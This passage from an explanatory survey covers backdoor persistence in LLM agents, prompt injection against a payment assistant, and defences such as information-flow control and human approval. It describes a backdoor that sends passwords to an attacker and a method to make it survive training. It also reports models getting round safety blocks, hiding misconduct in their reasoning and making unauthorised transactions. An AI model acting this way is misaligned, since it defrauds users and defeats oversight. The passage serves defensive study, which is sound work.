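In the early study *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write insecure code in response to a trigger. This backdoor survived later safety training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), Zhan, Lyu and colleagues followed a backdoor in programming agents of three sizes through two stages of clean training. When an agent saw a certain comment in code, the backdoor made it send a file of passwords to the attacker.

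At first this worked in all 100 test cases with the trigger. Zhan and colleagues then fine-tuned the agents on successful examples of programming work and gave them reinforcement learning on further tasks. They also tried a version of the backdoor that they had strengthened in advance to survive this training:

| Parameters | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
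|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Clean fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning removed almost none of the rest. In another test, with the trigger early in the task, the rate for the 30-billion-parameter agent rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. With only 100 cases, chance could easily explain that rise.

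Gradients help to explain why some backdoors survive. These gradients have one number for each of the model's weights, not for each colour value in a picture. After a small step of clean training,

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − *η* × (clean gradient · backdoor gradient)

Here *η* is the size of the step, and the dot means multiplying the two numbers for each weight and adding up the results. A low backdoor loss means a strong backdoor. Clean training therefore weakens the backdoor if the sum is negative and strengthens it if the sum is positive. For this reason, Zhan and colleagues adjusted the model before release to make the two gradients conflict less and the backdoor stronger.

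An attacker can also choose the trigger to help a backdoor survive fine-tuning, as Cui, Han and colleagues showed in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025). After clean fine-tuning on the task that the backdoor targeted, an ordinary backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 70%. The rate stayed at 100% for a backdoor whose trigger was chosen to match the clean gradients more closely.

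Making a backdoor persistent may make the model less capable. The 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming problems before Zhan and colleagues planted the backdoor, but only 6.7% afterwards, and 5.3% with the strengthened version. A buyer who compared it with the original would notice. The smaller models solved none of the problems even before the backdoor was planted, so their results don't show whether a capable agent could have a backdoor this persistent without visible damage.

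Training on clean data can even make a backdoor more active. The models that Hu and colleagues poisoned during pretraining rarely issued the hostile command at first, because they had not yet learned the format of a conversation. Fine-tuning on clean examples raised the largest model's rate with the file-path trigger to 92.0%, again with 32 attempts at each request, so testing only the pretrained model would have missed most of the danger. Later training hardly changed the rate.

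### Repairing a poisoned model

Retraining a model without the poisoned data works only if the owner has found nearly all of it. Otherwise, as Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion*, the remaining poison will put the trigger into the new model too. The experiments in which 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor suggest that retraining could fail if the owner misses even that few.

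The alternative is unlearning, which adjusts the weights without retraining. Schoepf and Foster developed a method for owners who know only some of the poisoned examples. It lowered accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on. *MUBox* (2025) tested several methods in the easier case where the owner knows all the poisoned examples, and still found that success varied greatly with the attack. For example, one method could no longer preserve the model's accuracy after attackers changed the labels of 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes how attackers can also target the repair itself, using poisoned data that makes unlearning slow and computationally intensive.

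Restoring an earlier version, or rollback, is usually much quicker. If hostile messages began arriving three weeks ago, the firm can go back to a four-week-old copy of its filter, provided it kept the copy and knows when the attack began. It also has to delete the hostile messages before the next retraining, or they will poison the filter again. To roll back the assistant's memory, the firm needs a record of when each note was written and where it came from.

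Rollback also reopens every security hole the firm has closed since the old version. It can't help if the poison was already in the supplier's pretraining data, because the firm then has no clean version to restore.

### Better on average, worse on old cases

Even an honest update can break things that used to work. Suppose an update raises the assistant's accuracy on 10,000 invoices from 95% to 96%, while 2% of all the invoices newly fail:

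| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| Old version wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The new version makes 400 mistakes, 100 fewer than the old one, but 200 of them are new. If staff have learned which invoices to check by hand, they may not look at those 200.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call such cases negative flips and measured them on ImageNet photographs. Replacing a small network with a larger one cut the error rate from 30.24% to 25.85%, but 4.89% of all the pictures were negative flips. Retraining the small network on the same data from different random starting weights left the error rate almost unchanged, but 6.44% of the pictures were negative flips.

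To reduce negative flips, Yan and colleagues penalised the new network for departing from the old one's output. The penalty was six times as heavy on training pictures that the old network had classified correctly. In the switch to the larger network, this cut negative flips from 4.89% to about 2.9%, but the error rate rose from 25.85% to 26.32%. Averaging 16 networks on each side of the update reduced negative flips to 1.64% and also lowered the error rate, but it takes 16 times as much computing to classify each picture.

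Researchers now use the same measure for updates to language models, according to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026). An update can cause similar losses in robustness. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) counts the inputs on which the old model withstood an attack but the new one does not. An attacker can look for such inputs with little effort by saving failed attacks and retrying them after each update.

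### Fast and slow updates

The firm thus has reasons both to install an update quickly and to wait. Suppose fraudsters have found a weakness that costs it $500 a day on average, and the supplier releases a fix. The fix has a 10% chance of containing a fault that would cost $20,000. Six days of testing would reveal the fault. Installing the fix at once has an expected cost of $2,000, while testing first costs $3,000 in fraud. If the fraud cost only $200 a day, testing would cost $1,200 and would be the better choice.

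The firm can also reduce the assistant's autonomy by having a clerk approve every payment during those six days. This limits the fraud while the firm tests the fix, but it takes up the clerk's time.

A cautious release proceeds in stages:

1. Run regression tests, which give the new version a fixed set of old cases and count negative flips. Costly cases and past attacks belong in the set.
2. Let the new version process real inputs alongside the old one, without acting on its answers.
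3. Give it a small share of the real work, then gradually more.
4. Monitor the results, and restore the old version if they get worse.

Support for these steps comes more from engineering practice than from experiments that compare releases with and without them. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that includes monitoring, versioning and continuous retraining, and Dang and colleagues recommend rollback for safety-critical systems. Naveed and colleagues cite an earlier review that found little evidence or practical guidance on monitoring in healthcare.

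A small trial will probably miss rare faults. If an update fails on 2% of cases, a trial of 150 cases has about a 95% chance of including at least one failure. For a fault that affects one case in 10,000, the trial would need about 30,000 cases to have the same chance. Someone also has to notice the failure. Naveed and colleagues point out that the correct answers are often unavailable while a system is running, so monitors check for unusual changes in its inputs and outputs instead. The firm might learn of a wrong payment only when a supplier complains weeks later.

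A trial without the trigger is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, however long it lasts. The agents that Zhan and colleagues tested after reinforcement learning did not send the password file in any of 100 cases without the trigger. To catch a backdoor, the firm has to check every action the assistant takes, and keep doing so long after the release is complete.

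## Experiments on agents: security measures and autonomy

An attacker could take money from the invented firm by hiding an instruction in a message, without poisoning any training data or stealing a password. Suppose a clerk asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail. One message is an invoice that appears to come from a regular supplier. A line in white type on a white background states that the supplier has changed banks and instructs the assistant to pay the new account today. The clerk cannot see the line, but the assistant reads it with the rest of the message. If the assistant follows the instruction, it uses its existing permission to pay invoices, so there is nothing unusual for ordinary security software to flag.

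### Instructions inside data

An agent works in a loop. The surrounding program sends the model the conversation so far, and the model either answers or requests a tool, such as "read mail". The program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that each message has a role, such as user or tool, but the program joins all the messages into a single string before the model reads them.

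The markers that separate the roles are therefore also text, and the model has learned how much weight to give them only from examples. A website can avoid SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, but a language model receives both instructions and data through one channel. Developers can train it to prioritize the user's instructions, but according to the review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), this reduces the risk without removing it.

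Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would only partly solve prompt injection. For example, an email that says "the department head has approved this refund" makes a claim without giving an instruction, and if the claim is true, paying the refund is right.

The test used 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. One version falsely claimed that the assistant already had authority to act, and the other made an ordinary request. Two widely available filters could hardly tell the versions apart. Given one email of each kind, one filter ranked the false claim as more suspicious 43% of the time and the other 59%, where guessing would give 50%.

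Training a model to resist prompt injection did not help either. In cases with the false claim, when the user had asked only for a summary, a Llama model sent an email 54.0% of the time, and a version with this training did so 88.2% of the time. The test prompt allowed some actions that the user had not requested, which may have confused both models. In another test, with more obvious injections, neither model sent anything.

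In what they call an informal argument, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without blocking some legitimate requests. For any action the firm sometimes wants, some email would justify it if true, and an attacker can write the same email. An assistant that relies only on the email must treat the genuine request and the attack alike. The argument does not apply if the assistant can check the claim elsewhere, such as in a database of approvals that outsiders cannot edit.

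### Many attempts

A low attack success rate can still be too high for an agent that reads mail all day. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Lowering the success rate to 0.1% reduces that chance to about 10%, but over 1,000 attempts it is again about 63%.

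Real attempts are not independent, and the risk usually grows more slowly than if they were. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests of the 2025 Anthropic model by the security firm Gray Swan. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% within ten and 99% within 100.

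This is probably because attacks succeed more often in some situations than in others. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success on one task in ten and no chance on the other nine. The average success rate is 1%, but after 100 attempts on each task, the attacker has almost certainly broken the weak task and none of the others.

Anthropic published attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its screen. The attacker succeeded in 0.54% of attempts, or about 15 of 2,800. All the successes were in one scenario, where the rate was about 7.5%. The average therefore understates the risk for a firm whose work resembles that scenario.

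### Rates measured in 2026

Gray Swan, government institutes and several AI companies built a shared test from attacks that people had written for a competition. Anthropic ran 1,130 of these attacks, which try to make agents steal data, destroy it or move money:

| Model | Success on one attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | not given | 2.6% |
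| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | not given | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | not given | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | not given | 43.9% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a figure of 8.5% within 15 attempts for the newer GPT-6 Astra, on a larger set of 1,810 attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0% on that set and 20.0% on the smaller one, so Astra's figure cannot be compared directly with those in the table.

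Rankings also depend on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests of hidden instructions, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Luna was the safest of the three in these tests but the least safe against Gray Swan's attacks. TechRepublic adds that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use.

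Both of Gray Swan's sets are fixed lists of attacks, so they share the weakness that Nasr and colleagues found in tests of older defences. Anthropic therefore also uses attackers who adapt. It tested 129 browser scenarios with ten attempts at each. When Opus 5 wrote out its reasoning first, 3.70% of attempts succeeded and 11 scenarios were broken. With two extra safeguards, none were. The same safeguards cut the number of broken scenarios for Opus 4.8 from 81 to 1.

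The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is optimistic about this result, but notes that OpenAI admitted in December that the problem may never be fully solved. Even if the 129 scenarios are typical of real use, finding no breaches in them is statistically compatible with a true breach rate of up to about 2.3%. Anthropic built both the safeguards and the test.

Still, the improvement within 2026 is large. In February, according to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 57.1% over 200 attempts, even with safeguards. Buyers could not compare such figures across companies that spring because, VentureBeat found, Anthropic had published prompt-injection tests for four kinds of use, OpenAI for one, and Google for none.

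### Training and filters, or fixed rules

Filters and training on attacks are probabilistic defences, which only make a successful attack less likely. In Anthropic's published browser-use tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an adaptive attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with an early set of filters and 1.4% with an improved set.

Opus 5 has one safeguard that inspects what the agent reads and another that inspects the actions it requests. Anthropic says an attack must defeat both independently. If each safeguard missed one attack in ten and the misses were unrelated, only one attack in 100 would get past both. But an email that looks like normal business could get past both for the same reason, and the combined miss rate would then be closer to one in ten.

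Deterministic defences use ordinary code to decide which actions the agent may take. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) recommends treating everything the model produces as a proposal, which a program then checks against fixed rules. A fraudster's email may still lead the model to propose a payment, but the program blocks it.

Two systems from 2025 apply this idea in different ways. CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, turns the user's request into a plan written as program code, and nothing the agent reads later can change that plan. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the agent read untrusted text and change its plan, but the agent then loses permission to take certain actions.

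### Information-flow control, step by step

FIDES attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and the confidentiality label lists who may read the data. When the agent combines data, the program combines the labels by two rules:

- The result is untrusted if any part of it is untrusted.
- Only people who may read every part may read the result.

If the clerk, the director and the lawyer may read one letter, and the director, the lawyer and the accountant may read another, then only the director and the lawyer may read a summary of both.

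Before each tool call, the program checks a policy. A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the decision to take it came from trusted data. Details that matter, such as the recipient, must be trusted too. Another policy lets the agent send data only to people allowed to read it.

These checks alone would stop most useful work, because an agent that has read one email from outside has untrusted text in its conversation and can no longer take consequential actions. FIDES therefore keeps such text away from the model that plans the work. Suppose the clerk asks for a summary of the three newest supplier emails, to be sent to the director:

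1. The program labels the clerk's request as trusted, and the planning model asks for the emails.
2. The program labels the emails' text as untrusted and stores it in variables. The planning model sees only the variables' names, such as "email 1 text".
3. The planning model asks a second model to summarise those variables. This quarantined model can read the text but has no tools. The program stores the summary in a new variable, also labelled untrusted.
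4. The planning model asks to send that variable to the director. The decision and the recipient both came from the clerk's request, so the check passes, and the program inserts the summary.

Malicious text in an email reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot make payments or send anything. The text can still make that model write a false summary, for example one that omits a competitor's bid.

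Some tasks require the planning model to use information from the text. If the clerk says "add any meetings they propose to my calendar", the next step depends on whether an email proposes one. The program can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. A hostile email can still cause a wrong answer, but a single "yes" cannot carry a new instruction. Costa and colleagues suggest letting some consequential actions depend on such short answers.

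That is reasonable for calendars but would be risky for payments, because a wrong "yes" to "is this invoice approved?" would be enough for a fraud to succeed.

### What the checks stop and what they cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the simulated office used in the study of twelve defences. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an agent with no defence and 20 against one that first selected tools for the task and discarded the rest. FIDES allowed 21 attacks with its policy checks off and none with them on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against the full system, but the researchers examined them and found the attacker had gained nothing the policies forbade.

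The share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack fell:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Same agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text in variables recovered much of the performance lost to the checks, except on travel tasks, where GPT-4o had trouble using the variables correctly. With o1, a model that reasons before it answers, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Many of the banking failures were intended, because those tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. A program cannot distinguish this from a prompt injection unless someone confirms that the file can be trusted.

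Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object to isolation because an agent barred from acting on outside text will ignore genuine approvals as well as forged ones. A person can settle such cases, so how burdensome a deterministic defence is depends on how often someone has to step in.

### Counting approvals

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a February paper mostly by Microsoft researchers, propose two measures of autonomy:

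- The approval load is the total number of times a person has to approve something, added up over the tasks that the agent completes.
- The completion rate at *k* is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most *k* approvals each.

For example, an agent attempts four tasks. It completes the first with no approvals, the second with one and the third with three, and fails the fourth. Its approval load is 4. Its completion rate is 25% if no approvals are allowed per task, 50% if one is allowed and 75% if three or more are allowed.

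They compared four agents. The basic agent asks before every consequential action, much as some commercial programming assistants do. The second is the same, except that it labels its data and asks only when an action fails the policy check. The third is FIDES, and the fourth is Prudentia, their own design, which builds on FIDES.

FIDES does not give its planning model the policies, so the model may open a variable needlessly and lose permission to act. Prudentia gives the model the policy for each tool and the label on its own conversation, and instructs it to justify opening a variable before it does so. Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse untrusted text, which relabels the text as trusted.

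Kolluri and colleagues illustrate endorsement with a harmless email that lists ten jobs, each requiring a consequential action. Endorsement lets the user approve the email once and have the agent do all ten jobs, whereas an agent that read the email without endorsement would need ten approvals.

They ran every agent five times on AgentDojo with each of four OpenAI models and reported these averages:

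| Model | Agent | Completed with any number of approvals | Approval load | Completed with no approvals | Completed with at most one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Basic | 72.2% | 59.4 | 28.0% | 63.1% |
| | Basic with labels | 72.2% | 39.4 | 38.4% | 66.6% |
| | FIDES | 56.3% | 7.8 | 50.3% | 54.6% |
| | Prudentia | 61.4% | 23.8 | 42.5% | 58.4% |
| o3-mini | Basic | 62.5% | 48.2 | 24.3% | 54.4% |
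| | Basic with labels | 62.5% | 32.4 | 35.5% | 58.8% |
| | FIDES | 64.3% | 18.8 | 50.1% | 60.8% |
| | Prudentia | 69.8% | 16.4 | 59.1% | 66.1% |
| o4-mini | Basic | 70.1% | 48.6 | 32.8% | 62.9% |
| | Basic with labels | 70.1% | 34.6 | 42.5% | 66.0% |
| | FIDES | 75.7% | 36.8 | 53.2% | 68.5% |
| | Prudentia | 73.2% | 19.2 | 59.4% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 72.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% | 63.2% |
| | Basic with labels | 72.3% | 40.4 | 43.4% | 66.2% |
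| | FIDES | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% | 72.7% |
| | Prudentia | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% | 79.5% |

Labels alone cut the approval load by about a fifth to a third, without changing what the agent did. Prudentia's advantage depends heavily on the model. With GPT-5, it needed about one approval for every eleven completed tasks, while the basic agent needed roughly three for every four. With GPT-4o, the only model of the four that does not reason before answering, Prudentia completed fewer tasks than the basic agent and needed three times as many approvals as FIDES.

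Prudentia also uses more computing than the basic agent with labels. With GPT-4o, its average cost per task was 3.9 to 6.3 cents, depending on the kind of work, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 cents for the basic agent. This is four to ten times as much, but still less than the cost of a minute of a clerk's time.

The second benchmark, WASP, uses copies of GitLab, a site where programmers share code, and the discussion site Reddit. The agent has to post a comment or vote for a post while hostile text on the page tries to divert it. According to *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), WASP's creators measured attack success rates of 16% to 86%. Kolluri and colleagues counted an attack as successful as soon as it diverted the agent, even if the attacker's goal was not reached:

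| Model | Site | Attack success, basic agent | Approvals per task, basic agent | Tasks completed, basic agent | Tasks completed, Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GitLab | 20.8% | 2.87 | 64.6% | 75.0% |
| | Reddit | 47.2% | 1.56 | 36.1% | 55.6% |
| o1 | GitLab | 29.2% | 3.08 | 62.5% | 85.4% |
| | Reddit | 36.1% | 1.67 | 47.2% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | GitLab | 14.6% | 3.65 | 72.9% | 72.9% |
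| | Reddit | 61.1% | 1.08 | 25.0% | 58.3% |
| o4-mini | GitLab | 25.0% | 3.06 | 64.6% | 72.9% |
| | Reddit | 52.8% | 1.00 | 36.1% | 63.9% |

No attack succeeded against Prudentia, and it never needed an approval. It also completed at least as many tasks with every model, because the hostile text stayed in variables and could not distract it. The paper gives no separate WASP figures for the other two agents, but it reports that FIDES did about as well as Prudentia and that the basic agent with labels did about as badly as the one without.

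The WASP tasks suit this kind of defence unusually well because an agent can vote for a post without reading it. A task that requires reading the post, such as "Fix the problem described in this post", would be a much harder test.

### Two baselines

Whether deterministic defences reduce or increase autonomy depends on the agent used for comparison. Earlier studies compared a defended agent that could never ask for help with an undefended one that could do anything, and found that the defence reduced the share of tasks completed by up to 30%. Kolluri and colleagues reply that nobody should let an undefended agent take consequential actions unsupervised. The defended agent does more on its own than an agent that asks every time.

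With o4-mini, Prudentia completed 59.4% of AgentDojo tasks without any approvals. An unsupervised agent with no defence would have completed 70.1%, and the agent that asks every time completed 32.8% without having to ask. With GPT-5, Prudentia completed 72.7% without approvals, about the same as the undefended agent's 72.3%. On this benchmark, then, Prudentia's shortfall with o4-mini came largely from the weakness of the planning model.

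A firm could also use a recent model with good filters and let it act without asking. Kolluri and colleagues left such agents out of their comparisons because the agents offer no guarantee. The firm would have to weigh a low measured rate of successful attacks, which a better attacker might raise, against a guarantee that holds only under certain assumptions.

Approvals also catch mistakes that no attacker caused. Kolluri and colleagues accept that information-flow control can replace approvals only as a protection against attacks. OpenAI tested models on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant cases, and in 7.4% when it had a written policy on when to ask the user first. For GPT-6 Astra, the rates were 6.8% and 4.3%. Labels would not have prevented these errors. OpenAI made the tasks difficult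 on purpose, so errors should be rarer in ordinary work.

### Assumptions behind the zeros

The guarantee against prompt injection depends on correct labels. In their test of FIDES, Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, and Kolluri and colleagues adopted the same policies for AgentDojo. A real firm does not know in advance where attacks will come from. For example, it might trust email from its own staff, but an employee could forward a stranger's message containing an attack. Labels also have to be kept when data is stored. If the assistant saves an untrusted claim as a note and later reads it back as trusted, the check will pass.

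Both systems also rely on the planning model and the tools being trustworthy. Something in the clerk's own request could trigger a backdoor in the planning model and cause it to request a hostile payment, and the program would treat that decision as trusted. A malicious tool could have instructions hidden in its description, which the planning model reads without any protection.

Some information can leak even when every label is right. Suppose the agent emails a supplier only if a confidential file mentions a merger. The supplier can learn of the merger just by receiving the email, even if it contains nothing from the file. Costa and colleagues decided not to block such leaks, because they would have had to forbid almost any visible action after the agent had read something secret. They also treat answers to the user as harmless, so a false account number can still reach the clerk, who may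 then type it into the bank's website.

Kolluri and colleagues assumed in their AgentDojo experiments that people approve every legitimate request and reject every hostile one, but people who see many requests may stop reading them. Endorsement makes such mistakes more serious, because a clerk who endorses an email with ten honest jobs and one hostile instruction allows all eleven. The approval load counts this as one approval, the same as agreeing to one small payment. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* recommends limiting each approval in time and scope, which would reduce the damage.

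The load also leaves out failed tasks, in which the agents often kept requesting actions that the policy did not allow. In practice, each request would have interrupted somebody. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may plan better, as GPT-5 did, but that extrapolates from four models.

### Rationing what an agent can do

Some designers limit which abilities an agent can combine instead of tracking labels. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison named one such combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send information out. If an agent has all three, an attacker can use a hostile message to instruct it to find secret information and send it to them. Removing any one of the three blocks this kind of theft.

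Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published later that year, covers more kinds of harm. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- It processes untrusted inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision, such as human approval.

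The firm's assistant has all three, since it reads strangers' mail, sees the accounts and makes payments. The firm could split it into two agents. One would read mail and draft ledger entries but could not pay or send anything. The other would make payments from the ledger and have no access to the mail. This only works if a person or a fixed rule checks the entries before they are paid, because otherwise the fraudster's account number would pass from one agent to the other.

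Two properties can also be enough to cause harm. For example, an agent that has no access to private data but can read web pages and post on the firm's public account could still publish a stranger's message in the firm's name.

Both rules are design advice, but they rest on a widely shared view of the danger. Anthropic, for instance, considers prompt injection especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and act for the user. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly recommends giving an agent only the tools its task needs and requiring approval before actions with wide effects.

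The second row of the FIDES table is the closest thing to a measurement of such a rule. That agent lost its consequential actions as soon as it read anything untrusted, much as the Rule of Two would require. It completed 37.5% of banking tasks instead of 98.8%, but no fewer travel tasks. Such a rule can therefore greatly reduce what an agent completes in some jobs and have little effect in others. FIDES can be seen as a finer version of the rule, because it restricts the agent according to the data used for each decision.

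### Autonomy, controllability and robustness

*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) claims that autonomy, controllability and robustness conflict in agents. Controllability is how easily people can understand, check and override the agent. The survey argues that people find it harder to follow and correct an agent that makes long plans on its own, and that making an agent robust often makes it more complicated and less transparent. It presents this as an interpretation and gives no measurements.

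Experiments show that the trade-off between autonomy and robustness depends on the agent's design. With GPT-5 and the same policies, the basic agent with labels completed 43.4% of AgentDojo tasks without approval, compared with 57.1% for FIDES and 72.7% for Prudentia. The first two designs were therefore not Pareto-efficient.

Evidence on controllability is thinner and mixed. OpenAI tested what its models do after a separate safety check has blocked an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none, so Astra, which was more robust to prompt injection, was also easier to stop. However, Astra's written reasoning was less likely to reveal misconduct, which makes the model harder to monitor. This fits the survey's claim that robustness can reduce transparency, but the two models differ in many ways, and there is no evidence that training against attacks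 caused the drop in transparency.

The fixed checks in FIDES are a counterexample to that claim. They make the agent more robust, and an engineer can read the rule that blocked a payment.

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) proves a three-way limit, but a different one. It concerns three goals for an agent: choosing the most useful action, reporting its confidence accurately and acting without asking. When tasks are uncertain and the user enforces a meaningful safety standard, an agent can fully achieve any two of these goals, but not all three. An agent that reports its doubts accurately will sometimes have to ask. The theorem does not cover robustness to attackers, so it does not support the survey's triangle.

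## Studies of human approval, takeover and trust

A firm that requires a clerk to approve its assistant's payments relies on the clerk to tell honest requests from hostile ones. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would always do this correctly. Experiments show that people often fail, sometimes so badly that their approval provides almost no protection.

### Levels of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published the best-known description of how people and machines share work in 2000, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. They refined a ten-level scale that, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), Sheridan and Verplank had devised for remotely operated undersea machines:

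| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to inform the person |
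| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person |

The difference between levels 5 and 6 matters when nobody is paying attention. If the clerk is at lunch, the system holds a hostile payment at level 5 but sends it at level 6.

A system can also operate at different levels for different parts of a job. Parasuraman and colleagues divided a job into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The invented firm's assistant could collect and sort invoices at level 7 or above but make payments at level 5.

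Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed a shorter scale based on the user's role:

| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks the user for preferences and expertise |
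| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only in particular situations |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision, and the user can only watch |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from ability. A designer can make a very capable agent stop before every step, or let an agent that can only use a calculator run without supervision.

Later descriptions of level 4 differ on when the agent involves the user. In *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the agent does so when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve. In the TrustX framework, it does so when a specified risk requires approval. This difference matters to the firm because an assistant that has accepted a forged invoice as genuine has met no obstacle and would have no reason to ask. A rule that requires approval for every new bank account would still apply.

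### How well people judge requests

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested three ways of asking for permission. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the day's tasks required, though no attacker was involved.

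The first group decided whether to allow each action. For the second group, a language model allowed eight of the necessary actions and referred the remaining ten actions, including all seven that overreached, to the participant. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

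Participants approved these shares of the overreaching actions they were asked about:

| Action beyond the task | Asked every time | Model filtered the requests | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
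| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy an airport lounge pass for $25 | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who decided on every action exercised some judgement. They approved 94.1% of the necessary actions, but also two in five of the others. Cutting the requests from 18 to ten didn't make people more careful.

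Writing rules in advance did not help either. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. The group that wrote rules blocked about 40% of overreaching actions, compared with about 60% in the group that decided on everything. Even so, all three groups felt similarly in control.

Yan could not establish why the third group approved so much. Perhaps people who have already set rules feel they have done their checking. The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited extra participants for that group alone after the initial random assignment. Participants risked no real money or data, and some of the "overreach", such as calling the airport, was arguably helpful.

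A larger experiment with a programming tool had much worse results. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

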